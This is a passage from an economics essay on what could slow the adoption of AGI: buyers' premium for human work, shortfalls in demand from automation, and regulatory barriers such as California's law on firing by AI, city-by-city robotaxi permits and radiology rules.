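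This is good evidence against a large premium for human design in cheap entertainment, but it does not rule out a modest one. The reported significance level (p = 0.79) implies a margin of error of roughly 6 cents, so the true premium could be as high as about 7 cents, nearly a fifth of what buyers in the first study offered for a human-designed game. Every human game also contained AI-written code, so buyers who wanted to avoid AI altogether had no game to choose. Conlon and Schwardmann add that their results may not extend to markets dominated by stars, such as music or books, and that buyers who knew the designer personally might behave differently.

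Many experiments with pictures and music find that people like the same work less when they learn that AI made it. In *Beauty Is Human*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) studied what happens when people aren't told, using an online test that Alexander's blog ran in 2024. In the test, 11,123 people judged whether a person or an AI had made each of 50 pictures. The median respondent got 60% right, when guessing would have given 50%.

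People judged their own favourite picture to be human-made 76.6% of the time, while others judged the same pictures to be human-made 54.6% of the time. Among those most hostile to AI art, 47% chose a favourite that an AI had made. In every group, whatever its opinion of AI art, between a third and two-fifths chose a favourite that they wrongly believed a person had made. The respondents volunteered through one blog and are not typical of art buyers, but they probably knew more about AI than most people.

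The human premium depends on buyers being able to tell who did the work. If they can't, a seller can pass off a machine's work as a person's and keep the premium. Reliable certificates would prevent this, and Imas expects certifying where things came from to be one of the jobs that emerge. The premium should be safer where the buyer meets the provider in person, as with a nurse or a waiter, at least until robots can pass for people.

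### Medicine, therapy, teaching and job interviews

In a 2024 study, *Influence of Believed AI Involvement on the Perception of Digital Medical Advice*, Moritz Reis, Florian Reis and Wilfried Kunde gave medical advice to 2,280 people. Participants found the same advice less reliable and less empathetic, and were less willing to follow it, when they believed that AI had helped write it, even if they believed a doctor had also been involved.

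Matan Rubin and colleagues did something similar with emotional support in *Comparing the Value of Perceived Human Versus AI-Generated Empathy* (2025). Across nine experiments, 6,282 participants described an emotional experience and received an AI-written reply. They found the reply more empathetic and supportive if they thought a person had written it. This effect was strongest for replies that expressed shared feeling and care, which fits Susskind's distinction between understanding a feeling and sharing it. Participants also consistently chose a human over an AI when they wanted emotional engagement.

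But people will also accept emotional help from a machine. In *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (2025), Michael Heinz and colleagues gave some of 210 adults a therapy chatbot and put the others on a waiting list. After four weeks, symptoms among the users with depression had fallen by 51% on average. Users reported a bond with the chatbot comparable to the one patients report with human therapists. The trial did not offer anyone a human therapist, so it shows only that people will use such a system when the alternative is to wait.

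Greg Kestin and colleagues compared an AI tutor with human teaching, though again the students did not choose between them. They taught 194 Harvard physics students one lesson with the tutor and another in an active-learning class. *AI Tutoring Outperforms In-Class Active Learning* (2025) reports that the median student learned more than twice as much from the tutor, in less time, and felt more engaged. Harvard students who already have lecturers and classmates may not miss human contact in a single lesson, and a parent choosing a primary school wants more than test results.

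The most useful evidence on choice comes from hiring. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI in recruitment, describes a field experiment by Brian Jabarian and Luca Henkel with 67,056 job applicants. The firm randomly gave each applicant a human interviewer, an AI interviewer or a choice between them, and human recruiters made every hiring decision. Applicants interviewed by the AI received more offers, and more of them started work and were still in the job shortly afterwards. In the 2025 version of their paper, Jabarian and Henkel reported that professional recruiters had expected the AI to produce worse results, and that 78% of applicants given a choice chose the AI.

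Applicants are an imperfect guide to buyers, because they paid nothing, may have wanted an interview at a convenient time, and were still judged by a person. But a job interview is a personal encounter with serious consequences, so a strong general preference for dealing with people should have appeared there.

### Work that people say should stay human

Simon Friis and James Riley of Harvard Business School asked 2,357 American adults which jobs AI should be allowed to take over. According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace*, each respondent rated a sample drawn from 940 occupations twice, once for current AI and once for AI that did the job better and more cheaply than people. Respondents supported automating 30% of occupations with current AI and 58% with the better AI. So for many jobs, they objected because current AI did not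 perform well enough.

Respondents still resisted automating the remaining 42% of occupations. According to Allwork.Space (2026), they had strong moral objections to automating about 12% of occupations, but supported using AI to assist workers in about 94%. Harvard Business School AI Institute reports that clergy, childcare workers and therapists were among the jobs where better and cheaper AI did not change their view. The blog post *Are some applications of AI repugnant?* (2026) reports 23,570 ratings in total, or about 25 for each occupation, so the result for any single job is rough.

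These percentages are shares of occupations, which vary greatly in size. Refusing AI childcare would affect many more workers than refusing AI clergy. Support for AI as an assistant could also allow extensive use of AGI, since an assistant could do most of the work in a job while a person kept the title.

Some people object to AI on principle. Marginal Revolution's *The moralization of artificial intelligence* (2026) quotes researchers who surveyed representative samples of Americans and found that a majority of AI's opponents would not change their views even if it proved safe and beneficial. These opponents may be a much smaller share of the public. Workers' doubts are often more practical. In a survey of 1,500 workers in 104 occupations, reported in Stanford HAI's *What Workers Really Want from Artificial Intelligence*, 45% doubted that AI was accurate and reliable and 23% feared losing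 their jobs.

These refusals are a doubtful guide to what people would buy. Friis and Riley asked what society should allow, not what respondents would choose for themselves late at night with no therapist available. People who tell a survey that they will pay more for human work may in practice pay the same for human and AI work, as the buyers of Conlon and Schwardmann's games did. Principled objections might predict votes better than purchases, and so limit AGI more through the law than through the market.

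### Whether the premium would survive a large price gap

A falling price for AGI would have a limited effect on the demand for people, because the gap in price can never exceed what the person charges. Suppose a therapist charges $150 an hour. If an equally good AGI costs $100, she keeps the clients who would pay at least $50 more for a person. If it costs $10, they must be willing to pay $140 more, and if it costs $1, $149 more. Most of the clients she lost would leave as the price fell from $100 to $10, and further falls would make little difference. By then, her remaining clients would be paying nearly the whole fee to have a human therapist.

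Richer clients could more easily afford to keep seeing a human therapist, as Imas argues. A therapist who lowered her fee would also keep more clients, but she would earn less. And many people who would use the AGI have never seen a therapist because they could not pay for one. Their alternative to the AGI would be no therapy, so its use could grow enormously without taking clients from human therapists.

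The experiments provide little evidence about premiums of this size. Buyers in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment could offer at most $1 and never had to choose between an expensive human game and an almost free machine one. Job applicants did not pay for their interviewers, and survey respondents only had to imagine that AI was cheaper.

Getting used to AI could shrink the premium or increase it. Conlon and Schwardmann's designers, both amateurs and professionals, expected their own games to fetch more than the AI's until they read the AI's idea. Starbucks, by contrast, brought back staff after several years of automation. Chess offers a longer test than either. Anyone can now play a program stronger than the world champion for free, yet people still pay to watch human players, who use those same programs to prepare for their games. But chess supports few professionals.

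## The view that buyers would lack the income

Most households live mainly on wages, and they would need money to buy AGI's products, however cheap these became, or to pay extra for a human therapist. The worry is that AGI would take away those wages. Firms would replace workers because AGI was cheaper, and the displaced workers would compete for the remaining jobs, which would push down wages there too. Households that lived on wages would then spend less, so firms would sell less and have less use for what AGI could make.

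When the insurer in the earlier example replaces its claims checkers, some of their former pay goes to the AGI's developer, and the insurer keeps the rest as profit or passes it on to customers through lower premiums. Total income therefore need not fall. The argument that buyers would lack income works only if the people who receive the money spend less of it than the workers did. This is plausible because they would mostly be shareholders, who tend to be richer and to save more.

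In a recession, people spend too little to buy everything firms could make, usually until prices, interest rates or government spending adjust. The shortfall can last for decades if people keep wanting to save more than firms want to invest, which economists call secular stagnation. AGI could also make a country permanently poorer without any shortfall of spending, if people could no longer save enough to maintain its buildings and machines. A remedy for one of these problems can make another worse.

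### Why firms would replace their own customers

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026) show in *The AI Layoff Trap* why competing firms would keep replacing workers even if they foresaw that this would reduce buyers' income. In their model, a firm that replaces a worker keeps the whole saving but bears only part of the lost sales, because the worker also bought from its rivals.

With a wage of $50 an hour and the paper's illustrative figures, AI does an hour's work for 30% of the wage, so the firm saves $35. The displaced worker makes up 30% of the lost pay from other sources and would have spent half of the rest on the industry's products, so the industry loses $17.50 in sales. If it has ten equal firms, each loses $1.75. Each further task costs more to integrate, and a firm keeps automating until the next one would cost $33.25 an hour, which is its saving minus its own lost sales. If the ten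 firms could bind themselves to a common limit, they would stop at $17.50, the saving minus the whole industry's lost sales. Without such a limit, they automate nearly twice as much as would be best for their combined profits.

A voluntary agreement would not hold, because each firm would gain by breaking it. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas consider six policies and find that only one fully removes the problem, a tax on each automated task equal to the sales that other firms lose because of it ($15.75 here).

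So a shortage of customers would not by itself stop firms from adopting AGI, though weak sales could deter some of them. If customers cancelled more than a third of their policies, the insurer in the earlier example would have too little claims checking to justify the cost of integration. Falling wages would also make employees cheaper to keep. Both effects would be small if the AGI did most of its own integration.

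The model covers one industry, and in its main version owners buy nothing from that industry. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas report that firms automate too much even when owners do buy from it. Firms in the model also sell everything they make, because the price falls until they do. Customers gain from the lower price, but Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas count only wages when they measure workers' losses. The model is better evidence that firms would ignore the damage they do to each other's sales than that AGI's products would go unsold.

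### The displacement loop

Chen (2026), in *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand*, adds a feedback loop. When firms sell less than they expected, their profit margins shrink, so they cut costs by replacing more workers, and this reduces spending again. Chen, who works in electrical and computer engineering at New York University, presents the model as a stress test and not a forecast. Its main equation is

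change in labour share = new tasks for people − adoption × replacement − 0.3 × shortfall in sales

How fast AI replaces workers depends on how fast it improves and on adoption, the fraction of automatable tasks that firms have automated. If new tasks for workers, such as checking AI's work, appear fast enough, labour's share of income holds steady or rises. If they appear more slowly, it falls to a lower level and settles there. In the worst case, self-reinforcing automation outpaces the new tasks, and labour's share heads towards zero unless the government steps in.

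In the stress test, adoption follows an S-shaped curve, slow at first, then fast, then slow again as it nears a ceiling of 80% of automatable tasks. Chen sets the curve's speed at 2.0, so adoption goes from a tenth of its ceiling to nine-tenths in about 2.2 years. At a tenth of that speed, it would take 22 years, closer to what Kapoor and Narayanan expect. The stress test therefore assumes that AI spreads quickly, which is what the slow and rapid views disagree about. Chen says that slower adoption would give institutions time to absorb the displaced workers.

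The other important setting is how fast AI improves. At 5% a year, the labour share declines gradually, much as it has in the past. At 20% a year, consumption falls by 5% to 12% over ten years if the government does nothing, compared with a 5% fall in the recession of 2007 to 2009. Chen also ran the model 2,000 times with random settings. In the median run, new tasks absorbed the displaced workers, but in about 14% of runs demand fell short by more than 30%. The 14% figure depends on the range of settings, so it is not the probability of a crisis.

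The loop might not run away. By Chen's formula, with the paper's own settings, AI would have to improve by about 44% a year for that to happen, before any allowance for new tasks. Even the "extreme" scenario, which Chen describes as explosive, has AI improving by only 40% a year. The loop also depends on sales falling short of what firms expect. Once firms expected weak sales, the equation's shortfall would be zero and only direct replacement would continue. The feedback therefore explains a sharp but temporary slump better than a permanent one.

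Chen also assumes that owners spend 15% of their income and workers spend 85%, although the paper cites estimates of 30% to 40% for owners. Chen acknowledges that using the lower figure strengthens the loop.

### Growth held back by demand

Most models of long-run growth assume that whatever an economy can make will find a buyer. In *Artificial Intelligence, Jobs, Inequality and Productivity*, Gries and Naudé (2018) changed a standard model, in which growth comes from new varieties of product, so that weak demand could slow growth. They wanted to explain why unemployment was low and wages and productivity were stagnant while AI was advancing. They argue that if workers receive a smaller share of income and spending stagnates as a result, there will be less innovation and slower growth. This shortfall in spending could last much longer than a recession.

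In a later paper, *Artificial Intelligence, Income Distribution and Economic Growth*, Gries and Naudé drop the common assumption of a single "representative household" that receives all wages and profits. With only one household, moving a dollar from wages to profits doesn't change who receives it or how they spend it. If workers and owners are different people with different spending habits, that shift can reduce spending. They also find that AI can lower the labour share no matter how easily it substitutes for people, whereas Nordhaus's supply-side route to very fast growth requires an elasticity of substitution above 1.

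The fit with the economy of 2018 is weak evidence for the theory. Few firms had put AI to much use by then, and slow adoption would also explain why AI had so little effect on jobs or productivity. Gries and Naudé themselves list slow diffusion among the reasons to expect few job losses.

### Robots Are Us

*Robots Are Us* (Benzell, Kotlikoff and colleagues, 2017) also concludes that more supply can lead to less demand over time, but by a different mechanism. People in its model work and save for about thirty years when young, then live on their savings for about thirty years when old. Some workers write code, which firms combine with buildings and machines to make goods, and others provide services such as art and psychology. Young people's savings pay for the buildings and machines that the next generation will use.

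Then a new technology makes code last longer, so that 70% of it survives from one generation to the next instead of none. At first programmers earn more, because they can also sell the future use of what they write. But later programmers have to compete with the code that earlier ones left behind. Their pay falls, many of them move into services, and pay falls there too. The young then save less, and they put part of their savings into rights to old code instead of new machines.

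National income rises by 16% at first, then falls to 13% below its starting level. Pay rises by 11%, then falls to 32% below its starting level. The economy ends up with over 50% more code but 65% less physical capital. People who are young when the technology arrives are 14% better off over their lifetimes, and those born much later are 17% worse off.

This loss is permanent, but it comes from a shortage of money to buy the next generation's machines, not from a lack of spending. Everyone has a job throughout, and firms sell all they make. The technology in the model also falls short of AGI, because people still write all the new code and provide all the services.

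The result depends heavily on saving. If the young save 95% of their resources instead of 20%, national income peaks at 41% above its starting level and settles at 18% above it, with pay almost unchanged. Nobody saves that much, but the case shows that the loss comes from too little saving. Benzell and colleagues add that the bad outcome depends on each generation keeping its gains. Parents who cared enough about their descendants would pass some on, but the studies cited in the paper suggest that few do so on the scale required.

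### If half of all wages disappeared

Suppose an economy produces output worth 100 a year and pays 56 of it in wages, which is Chen's figure for the American labour share. The other 44 goes to owners. Workers spend 85% of their income. Owners spend either 15% of theirs, as Chen assumes, or 35%, which is in the middle of the estimates. Investment, government purchases and net exports make up the rest of spending. AGI then takes over work that earned half of all wages. If firms still sell everything they produce, workers receive 28 and owners 72. The table shows how far consumption would fall, and ways to fill the gap so that total demand stays at 100.

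| | Owners spend 15% | Owners spend 35% |
|---|---|---|
| Consumption before | 54.2 | 63.0 |
| Consumption after | 34.6 | 49.0 |
| Gap to fill | 19.6 | 14.0 |
| Share of income that owners would have to spend | 42% | 54% |
| Or extra investment, or government purchases paid for by borrowing | 19.6 | 14.0 |
| Or payments to workers, funded by borrowing | 23.1 | 16.5 |
| Or payments to workers, funded by taxing owners | 28.0 | 28.0 |

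If the state taxes owners to pay workers, it has to replace all the lost wages, however much owners spend, because only full replacement gives each group its old income back. This would take 39% of the owners' income. Chen derives the same condition, that transfers avert the crisis only if they keep pace with the fall in the labour share.

Falling prices would offset part of the lost income. If competition forced firms to pass on all the wages they saved, prices would fall by 28%, and the remaining 28 in wages would buy what 38.9 used to buy. The gap would shrink from 19.6 to 12.0, or from 14.0 to 8.6. But mortgage payments do not fall with prices. Chen estimates that for a borrower whose income is one and a half times the payments due on a loan, a permanent 20% pay cut would raise the yearly chance of default from about 2% to 18%.

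Keeping demand at 100 would prevent a slump, but selling everything AGI could make would require more demand. If AGI raised potential output to 150 while wages stayed at 28, and owners spent 35% of their income, consumption would be 66.5. Investment, government purchases and net exports would have to rise from 37 to 83.5 to buy the remaining output. Unless they rose that much, or the state transferred more to workers, some of the available AGI would go unused even though it was cheap.

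### Which replies work in which model

Korinek and Juelfs (2022), in *Preparing for the (Non-Existent?) Future of Work*, call it a fallacy that an economy needs people to earn wages so that they can buy its products. The output needs buyers, but they could live on profits, rent or government payments. They need not be people, since an economy could spend everything on machines that make more machines, and data centres could replace its farms. The explosive growth in Erdil and Besiroglu's models comes from investment of this kind. Such an economy is possible, but investors would still have to want to keep accumulating machines when few people were buying the final products.

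How well each reply works depends on the model.

| Reply | Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas | Chen | Benzell and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owners spend more | Helps if they buy the industry's products | Closes the gap | Makes things worse, because less is left to invest |
| Firms invest in computing | Outside the model | Closes the gap while it lasts | Helps if it adds to the stock of machines |
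| Prices fall | They already do, which is how firms lose revenue | Narrows the gap unless pay falls faster | They already adjust, and capital still shrinks |
| Government transfers income | A basic income supports sales, but firms automate just as much | Closes the gap if the government acts quickly | Helps if the state or the recipients save the money |
| Central bank loosens money | Outside the model | Helps for a time | No slump to cure, since everyone has a job |

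Chen proposes moving money to people who will spend it. Benzell and colleagues recommend taxing the workers who gain from the technology and saving the proceeds, which would maintain the capital stock and build up a fund to pay later workers a basic stipend. Taxing and saving during a shortfall of spending would deepen the shortfall. If the problem were too little saving, moving money to people who will spend it would speed up the loss of capital.

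Remedies also take time. Chen estimates that a central bank can act within months, but that new transfer programmes take one to three years and retraining three to ten. If adoption goes from a tenth to nine-tenths of its ceiling in about two years, new transfers could easily come too late. If it took decades, there would be time for all these remedies, so people who expect AGI to spread slowly have less reason to fear a slump.

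### Who would own the systems and receive the income

The owners' share of income matters more for demand when there are few owners. Gries and Naudé summarise work by the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz, who identify two ways AI could worsen inequality. The profits from an innovation may go to a few companies, and AI may change which kinds of workers employers want. Korinek and Juelfs cite later models by Korinek and Stiglitz in which wages fall even though output rises and people invest in more capital.

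High earners could lose income too. Chen cites estimates that the highest-income fifth of American households accounts for 47% to 65% of consumer spending. Many of them do knowledge work, which AGI would affect first. A 10% fall in their income could cut total consumption by 4.7% to 6.5% if they reduced their spending in proportion.

Employers are unlikely to spread ownership on their own. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas show that if workers in an industry of ten firms spend half their income on the industry's products, a firm that shared $1 of profit with its workers would get back only 5 cents in sales. If governments required profit-sharing, firms would automate somewhat less, though still too much.

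Making software free would not reliably solve this problem. Benzell and colleagues simulate a rule that all existing code must be open source. Firms use the free code and hire 30% fewer programmers, programmers' pay falls by 25%, and national income ends up 8% below its starting level. But in the simulation, human programmers' pay funds investment, so this effect would be weaker if AGI wrote most of the code.

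Korinek and Juelfs consider the extreme case in which a machine that can replace a worker costs less than keeping the worker alive, which they call the economic redundancy of labour. Competitive wages would then be too low to live on, so people would need capital of their own or benefits. They prefer a universal basic income to benefits that require recipients to work, and they would shift taxes from work towards land, pollution and whatever else gained from the technology at workers' expense. They think it would be best to phase out work gradually, beginning with people whose work produces little and who do not enjoy it. Jobs in human services would delay the need for these measures, but only while customers had enough income to pay for the services.

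These proposals are easiest to carry out in a country where the owners live. If an insurer in a small country replaced its staff with an American company's AGI, much of the money it had paid in local wages would go to foreign shareholders. The country's government could tax the insurer's profits or its use of AGI, but it would have little ability to tax the shareholders.

Korinek and Juelfs warn that mass misery could lead to political instability. Unequal gains could also turn people against AGI long before that. In the example where output rises to 150, average income is 50% higher, but workers have lost half their income. Anyone who owned no shares would gain only through lower prices, and would have good reason to support limits on AGI's use. Korinek and Juelfs think redistributing more should in principle be easy in such a productive economy. In the example, a payment of 28 would restore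 workers' old income and leave owners with 94, more than twice the 44 they started with. But workers would have to trust the government to keep making that payment every year, after employers no longer needed their work.

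## The view that governments, professions and voters would keep AGI out

Workers who doubted that such payments would last could ask instead for a law against replacing them. A government can keep a machine out of a job even when the machine does the work well, buyers want it and its developer is willing to sell it. On Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander calls regulation a very strong reason to expect a long diffusion gap. Regulation accounts for much of his probability that the gap would last more than three years and almost all of his probability that it would last more than ten.

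### How the law can keep out a machine that works

Some rules forbid a replacement outright. Others add to the costs in the buyer's condition until the replacement no longer pays.

Occupational licensing reserves certain work for people who have completed the required training and passed the exams. A machine cannot hold a licence, so a company cannot sell an AGI's services as those of a doctor or lawyer. In August 2025, Illinois banned the use of AI to provide therapy, although licensed therapists may still use it for scheduling and similar tasks. But most licensing rules do not limit how much help the licence holder gets. If lawyers could handle ten times as many cases by signing what an AGI drafted, the rules would still require a lawyer, but the country would need far fewer of them.

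Product approval requires the maker to show a regulator that a system is safe before selling it. This suits products that change slowly. Nearly all of the recent fall in the price of AI came from new models, so a hospital that had to wait for each model to be approved could always be paying the higher price of an older one.

Liability rules determine who pays when a machine makes a mistake. An insurer with no record of such mistakes cannot easily price the risk, and may charge a lot or refuse cover. This obstacle should shrink as the record grows, if someone is allowed to use the system in the meantime.

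Unions can negotiate limits on automation. The contract for dockworkers on the American East and Gulf coasts, which runs until September 2030, rules out fully automated port equipment that some foreign terminals already use. Such agreements bind only the employers that sign them. Public bodies can also refuse to buy machine work, or require that a person make the final decision when they do buy it.

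A place that limits data centres can still use AI, because the computing can be done elsewhere. For several years from the early 2020s, Ireland in effect stopped connecting new data centres around Dublin to its grid, but people in Dublin could still use AI. If many places did the same, AGI would cost more everywhere, including in places that welcomed it.

Legislators sometimes loosen such rules before they take effect. The European Union's AI Act requires risk management and human oversight for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring and lending. These requirements were due to begin in August 2026, but an amendment that came into force that July postponed some to December 2027 and others to August 2028.

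### California's law on firing by AI

California's new law on automated decisions about employees also became weaker before it passed. According to CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026), the law takes effect on 1 July 2027 and carries a civil penalty of $500 per violation. Employers may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or fire anyone, according to CDF Labor Law's *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026). If they rely primarily on one, a person must review the decision and the employer must notify the worker. The state's union federation sponsored the bill, and a California Senate press release gives the final votes as 28–10 and 53–14.

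Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a broader bill in 2025 that also covered hiring and promotion. HR Dive reports that he objected to its notification requirements for businesses using "even the most innocuous tools". Legislators then narrowed the 2026 bill, removing provisions from earlier versions that allowed workers to sue for damages and that covered "deactivation", the usual term for removing a driver from a ride-hailing app. The final law also lets a union waive the protections in a collective agreement, and exempts some defence and aerospace work.

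The law would do little to keep AGI out of Californian firms. An AGI could collect the evidence and recommend a dismissal, and a manager would have to review it. If the review took two hours at $75 an hour, it would add $150 to the cost of each dismissal. The law also does not restrict the reasons for replacing someone. The insurer in the earlier example could still give all its claims checking to an AGI, as long as a person decided to dismiss the checkers.

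### Robotaxis, city by city

Driverless taxis are a better test, because there is good evidence that they work and some cities still forbid them. Waymo is the largest operator in the United States. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) describes a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body that insurers fund. The study covered about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 and counted only crashes that a person would normally report to the police. Waymo's cars had 68% fewer of these per mile than human drivers, and 81% fewer crashes with injuries.

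Waymo reports that its cars had about three crashes that killed or seriously injured someone over 271 million miles up to June 2026, where human drivers would have had about 58. The comparison is Waymo's own, but it uses crash reports that the company must file with the federal safety regulator. It also does not adjust for serious crashes that human drivers fail to report, which if anything makes human drivers look safer than they are.

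The table compares these results with the dates of service and permission. The two safety columns differ partly because IIHS counts crashes without injuries and partly because Waymo adjusts the figures for human drivers to reflect the streets its cars use most.

| City | Public driverless service | All reportable crashes, compared with people (IIHS) | Crashes with injuries, compared with people (Waymo) | Permission |
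|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 2020 | 76% fewer | 71% fewer | Governor's order, 2018 |
| San Francisco | 2022 | 35% fewer | 90% fewer | State approved paid service in August 2023 |
| Los Angeles | 2023 or 2024 | 71% fewer | 65% fewer | State approved paid service in March 2024 |
| Austin | 2024 | 4% more (small sample) | 84% fewer | State law, 2017 |
| Las Vegas | 2026 | No figure | No figure | State law, 2011 |
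| San Diego | September 2026 | No figure | No figure | State approval, August 2026 |
| New York | None | No service | No service | Governor withdrew a proposal in early 2026 |
| Washington, D.C. | None | No service | No service | Council committee rejected a bill in November 2026 |

IIHS dates the Los Angeles service to 2023, but the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo expands to Torrance, Manhattan Beach and other corners of L.A. County* (2026) dates it to 2024.

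The law did not delay robotaxis in Las Vegas or Austin. Infobae's *Estados Unidos quiere regular los robotaxis* (2026) notes that Nevada allowed autonomous cars on its roads in 2011, years before any were ready. Waymo arrived in Las Vegas fifteen years later, and the wait in Texas was seven years. Companies spent most of that time making the cars work and, later, choosing where to send them.

The last obstacle to Waymo's robotaxi service in San Diego was legal. Sinkewicz (2026), in *Waymo gets regulatory approval to scale up robotaxi service across California*, reported the state's approval on 15 August, and UA.News' *Waymo to expand US robotaxi areas by nearly 250 square miles* dates the first public rides to 1 September. Waymo opened within about two weeks of getting permission, so it was already waiting for it, although the dates do not show for how long.

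New York and Washington keep out driverless taxis for political reasons. Governor Kathy Hochul proposed in January 2026 to legalise commercial robotaxi pilots in New York state, though not in New York City, and withdrew the plan a month later. Popa (2026), in *New York City has defeated Waymo*, attributes the company's exclusion from the city to the mayor, the unions and the taxi lobby, not to any technical problem. Waymo has tested its cars in Washington for more than two years, but the city's law requires a safety driver behind the wheel.

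The Washington bill would have allowed robotaxis by 2028. Fox 5 DC's *Updated DC bill aims to regulate autonomous vehicles by 2028* reports that it would have capped the total at 800 vehicles across all companies and given ride-hailing drivers the right to organise. It failed on a 3–3 vote. Ibrahim, in *D.C. Rejects Robotaxis To Protect Jobs*, written for the libertarian magazine Reason, says the council acknowledged the safety evidence and the bill failed mainly because of concern for existing jobs. According to Fox 5 DC's *Legislation to bring autonomous vehicles to DC fails*, the mayor-elect, Janeese Lewis George, also argued that the technology was still in its test phase. All three opponents said they would like to see driverless cars in the city eventually, so the vote may only delay them.

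The fees in the bill would probably not have kept Waymo out. The original version charged $6 million for a three-year permit and 15 cents a mile. For a company running 200 cars, the limit in the final version, the permit would have cost $10,000 per car each year. The mileage fee would have added $7,500 for a car that covered 50,000 miles a year. If a driver costs $20 an hour and a taxi averages 15 miles an hour, a driver would cost about $67,000 for the same miles, and the fees would have been about a quarter of that.

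A proposal in Minneapolis would require a paid human monitor in every autonomous vehicle. The company would then pay for both the sensors and the person, which would eliminate the saving from automation. Waymo calls the proposal a ban in practice. Legislators could do the same to AGI in an office by requiring a qualified person to check each piece of work in full.

Some objections concern work that the machine does not do. *When You Take Away the Drivers* (The Progressive, 2026), written by a wheelchair user, notes that drivers lower the ramp and strap the chair in place, which a self-driving car does not do, however well it drives. For this passenger, the limit is partly technical, and a law requiring accessible cars would solve only part of the problem. An AGI with a capable robot body could drive, lower the ramp and secure the chair.

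Robotaxis are still uncommon even where they are permitted. Waymo provides 500,000 paid rides a week across 15 cities, an average of fewer than 5,000 a day in each, far fewer than the car trips people make in a large American city. The remaining limits are the number and cost of the cars and the areas they cover. Waymo introduced a cheaper model in May 2026.

Alexander estimates that regulation delayed Waymo by about five years, and he takes this as a sign that regulation is not so slow. The figure seems too high for Las Vegas, where the law was ready first. It may prove too low for New York, which still has no opening date six years after the Phoenix launch.

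He also argues that AI would succeed in jobs that need no approval, and that evidence of this success would win approval elsewhere. The spread of robotaxis from one city to fifteen gives this some support. But his argument works better against fear of accidents than against fear of unemployment. In Washington, the council members who worried about jobs already had the safety evidence, and a more successful robotaxi would threaten more jobs.

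### Radiology and the difference between use and replacement

Robotaxis need permission to replace the driver, whereas radiology AI mostly has permission to assist, and hospitals have used it while employing more radiologists. Prospect's *Artificial intelligence isn’t magic. It’s just weird* (2025) reports that the Mayo Clinic, a leading American hospital group, uses more than 250 AI models, mainly in radiology. The clinic employs 55% more radiologists than in 2016, when Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training them.

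Regulatory approval was not the main obstacle to using AI in medicine. By mid-2025 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised more than 1,000 devices that use AI, most of them for radiology. In 2018 it authorised a system that detects diabetic eye disease without a clinician reading the image. Regulators can therefore approve a machine that works alone, at least for a narrow task whose result leads only to a referral.

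In some tasks, AI has been accurate enough to save a lot of work. In Sweden, the MASAI trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women either to standard breast screening, in which two radiologists read each scan, or to screening in which AI sorted the scans by risk. One radiologist then read most of the scans in the AI group, and two read the riskiest. Radiologists in the AI group made 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers, but at least one radiologist still read every scan.

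In the United States, the law requires a qualified physician to interpret every mammogram. If AI could safely clear low-risk scans alone, this rule would delay its use. For most other scans, the limits seem to be technical and commercial. A typical approved tool looks for one or a few conditions, so a hospital would need many of them to cover what a radiologist might notice, and each costs money to buy and connect. Radiologists also consult with other doctors, carry out procedures and supervise scans.

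Rising demand probably explains some of the hiring. Older patients need more scans, and faster reading lets a hospital offer more of them. Hospitals can therefore hire more radiologists while using AI heavily. The rules on who may sign a report would be properly tested only by a machine that could do everything a radiologist does, because technical limits would no longer hold it back.

### Technologies that countries refused

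AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* collects cases in which someone could have gained a lot from a technology but held back because it might harm others. AI Impacts researcher Jeffrey Heninger has investigated three of them. The table gives the forgone value estimated in AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued*.

| Technology | Estimated value forgone | What kept the refusal going |
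|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power, in some countries | $1–10 billion and 1,000–10,000 lives a year | Local opposition that became national, political decisions, memorable accidents |
| Geoengineering (cooling the planet, for example by putting reflective particles in the upper atmosphere) | $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century | Scientists and campaigners who opposed the experiments needed first |
| Vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers | $1–10 trillion and 100,000–1 million lives during COVID-19 | Ethics boards that take the blame for harm and get little credit for benefits |

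These estimates are very rough. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* gives a range for the COVID-19 trials with a low end of thousands of lives and billions of dollars. It also notes the main weakness of all three cases, which is that it is unclear who could have captured the value. A vaccine maker that finished its trials a month earlier might have saved many lives without earning much more.

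Firms that replaced workers with AGI would keep much of the saving, so they would have good reason to lobby for permission to use it, as Waymo does for its driverless cars. AI Impacts expects AI's value to be easier to capture than that of nuclear power or geoengineering.

Regulators would face much the same blame over AGI as they do now. An official who approves an AI doctor may lose her job if it kills a patient, but nobody will blame her for the patients it would have saved had she approved it a year sooner. Accidents can also change opinion for decades. Opponents of nuclear power still cite Fukushima. Robotaxis have had one comparable accident so far, in October 2023, when a car run by Cruise dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street. Cruise's owner, General Motors, gave up on robotaxis a year after California suspended the company's permit. But the state suspended only Cruise's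 permit, and it went on to expand the permission of Cruise's rival Waymo.

Refusing nuclear power also kept it from improving. At first, each doubling of capacity cut the cost per kilowatt by a roughly constant fraction. From about 1970, stricter rules and public opposition reduced building, so engineers learned less and plants stayed expensive, which gave people another reason not to build them. In the United States, safety rules raised construction costs about tenfold. AGI could avoid this problem more easily, because a developer could improve it through software or research work while it was barred from hospitals. But some knowledge comes only from doing the banned work, and a worldwide ban on AI surgeons would leave them short of practice.

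AI Impacts lists genetically modified crops and the genetic engineering of people as plausible cases that it has not investigated. The European Union allows its farmers to grow only one modified crop, a type of maize, but it imports millions of tonnes of modified soya for animal feed. Europeans therefore still eat meat from animals raised on crops that their own farmers may not grow. A country that banned AGI from its offices could similarly buy insurance, software or legal research from countries that allowed it.

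Human cloning is weak evidence that governments could keep out a technology in wide demand, because hardly anyone wants it. Dozens of countries have banned cloning to produce a child since scientists cloned a sheep in 1996, and the bans have held. But fertility treatment already gives most couples who seek it a child of their own, and almost no industry lost money because of the bans.

### What people tell pollsters

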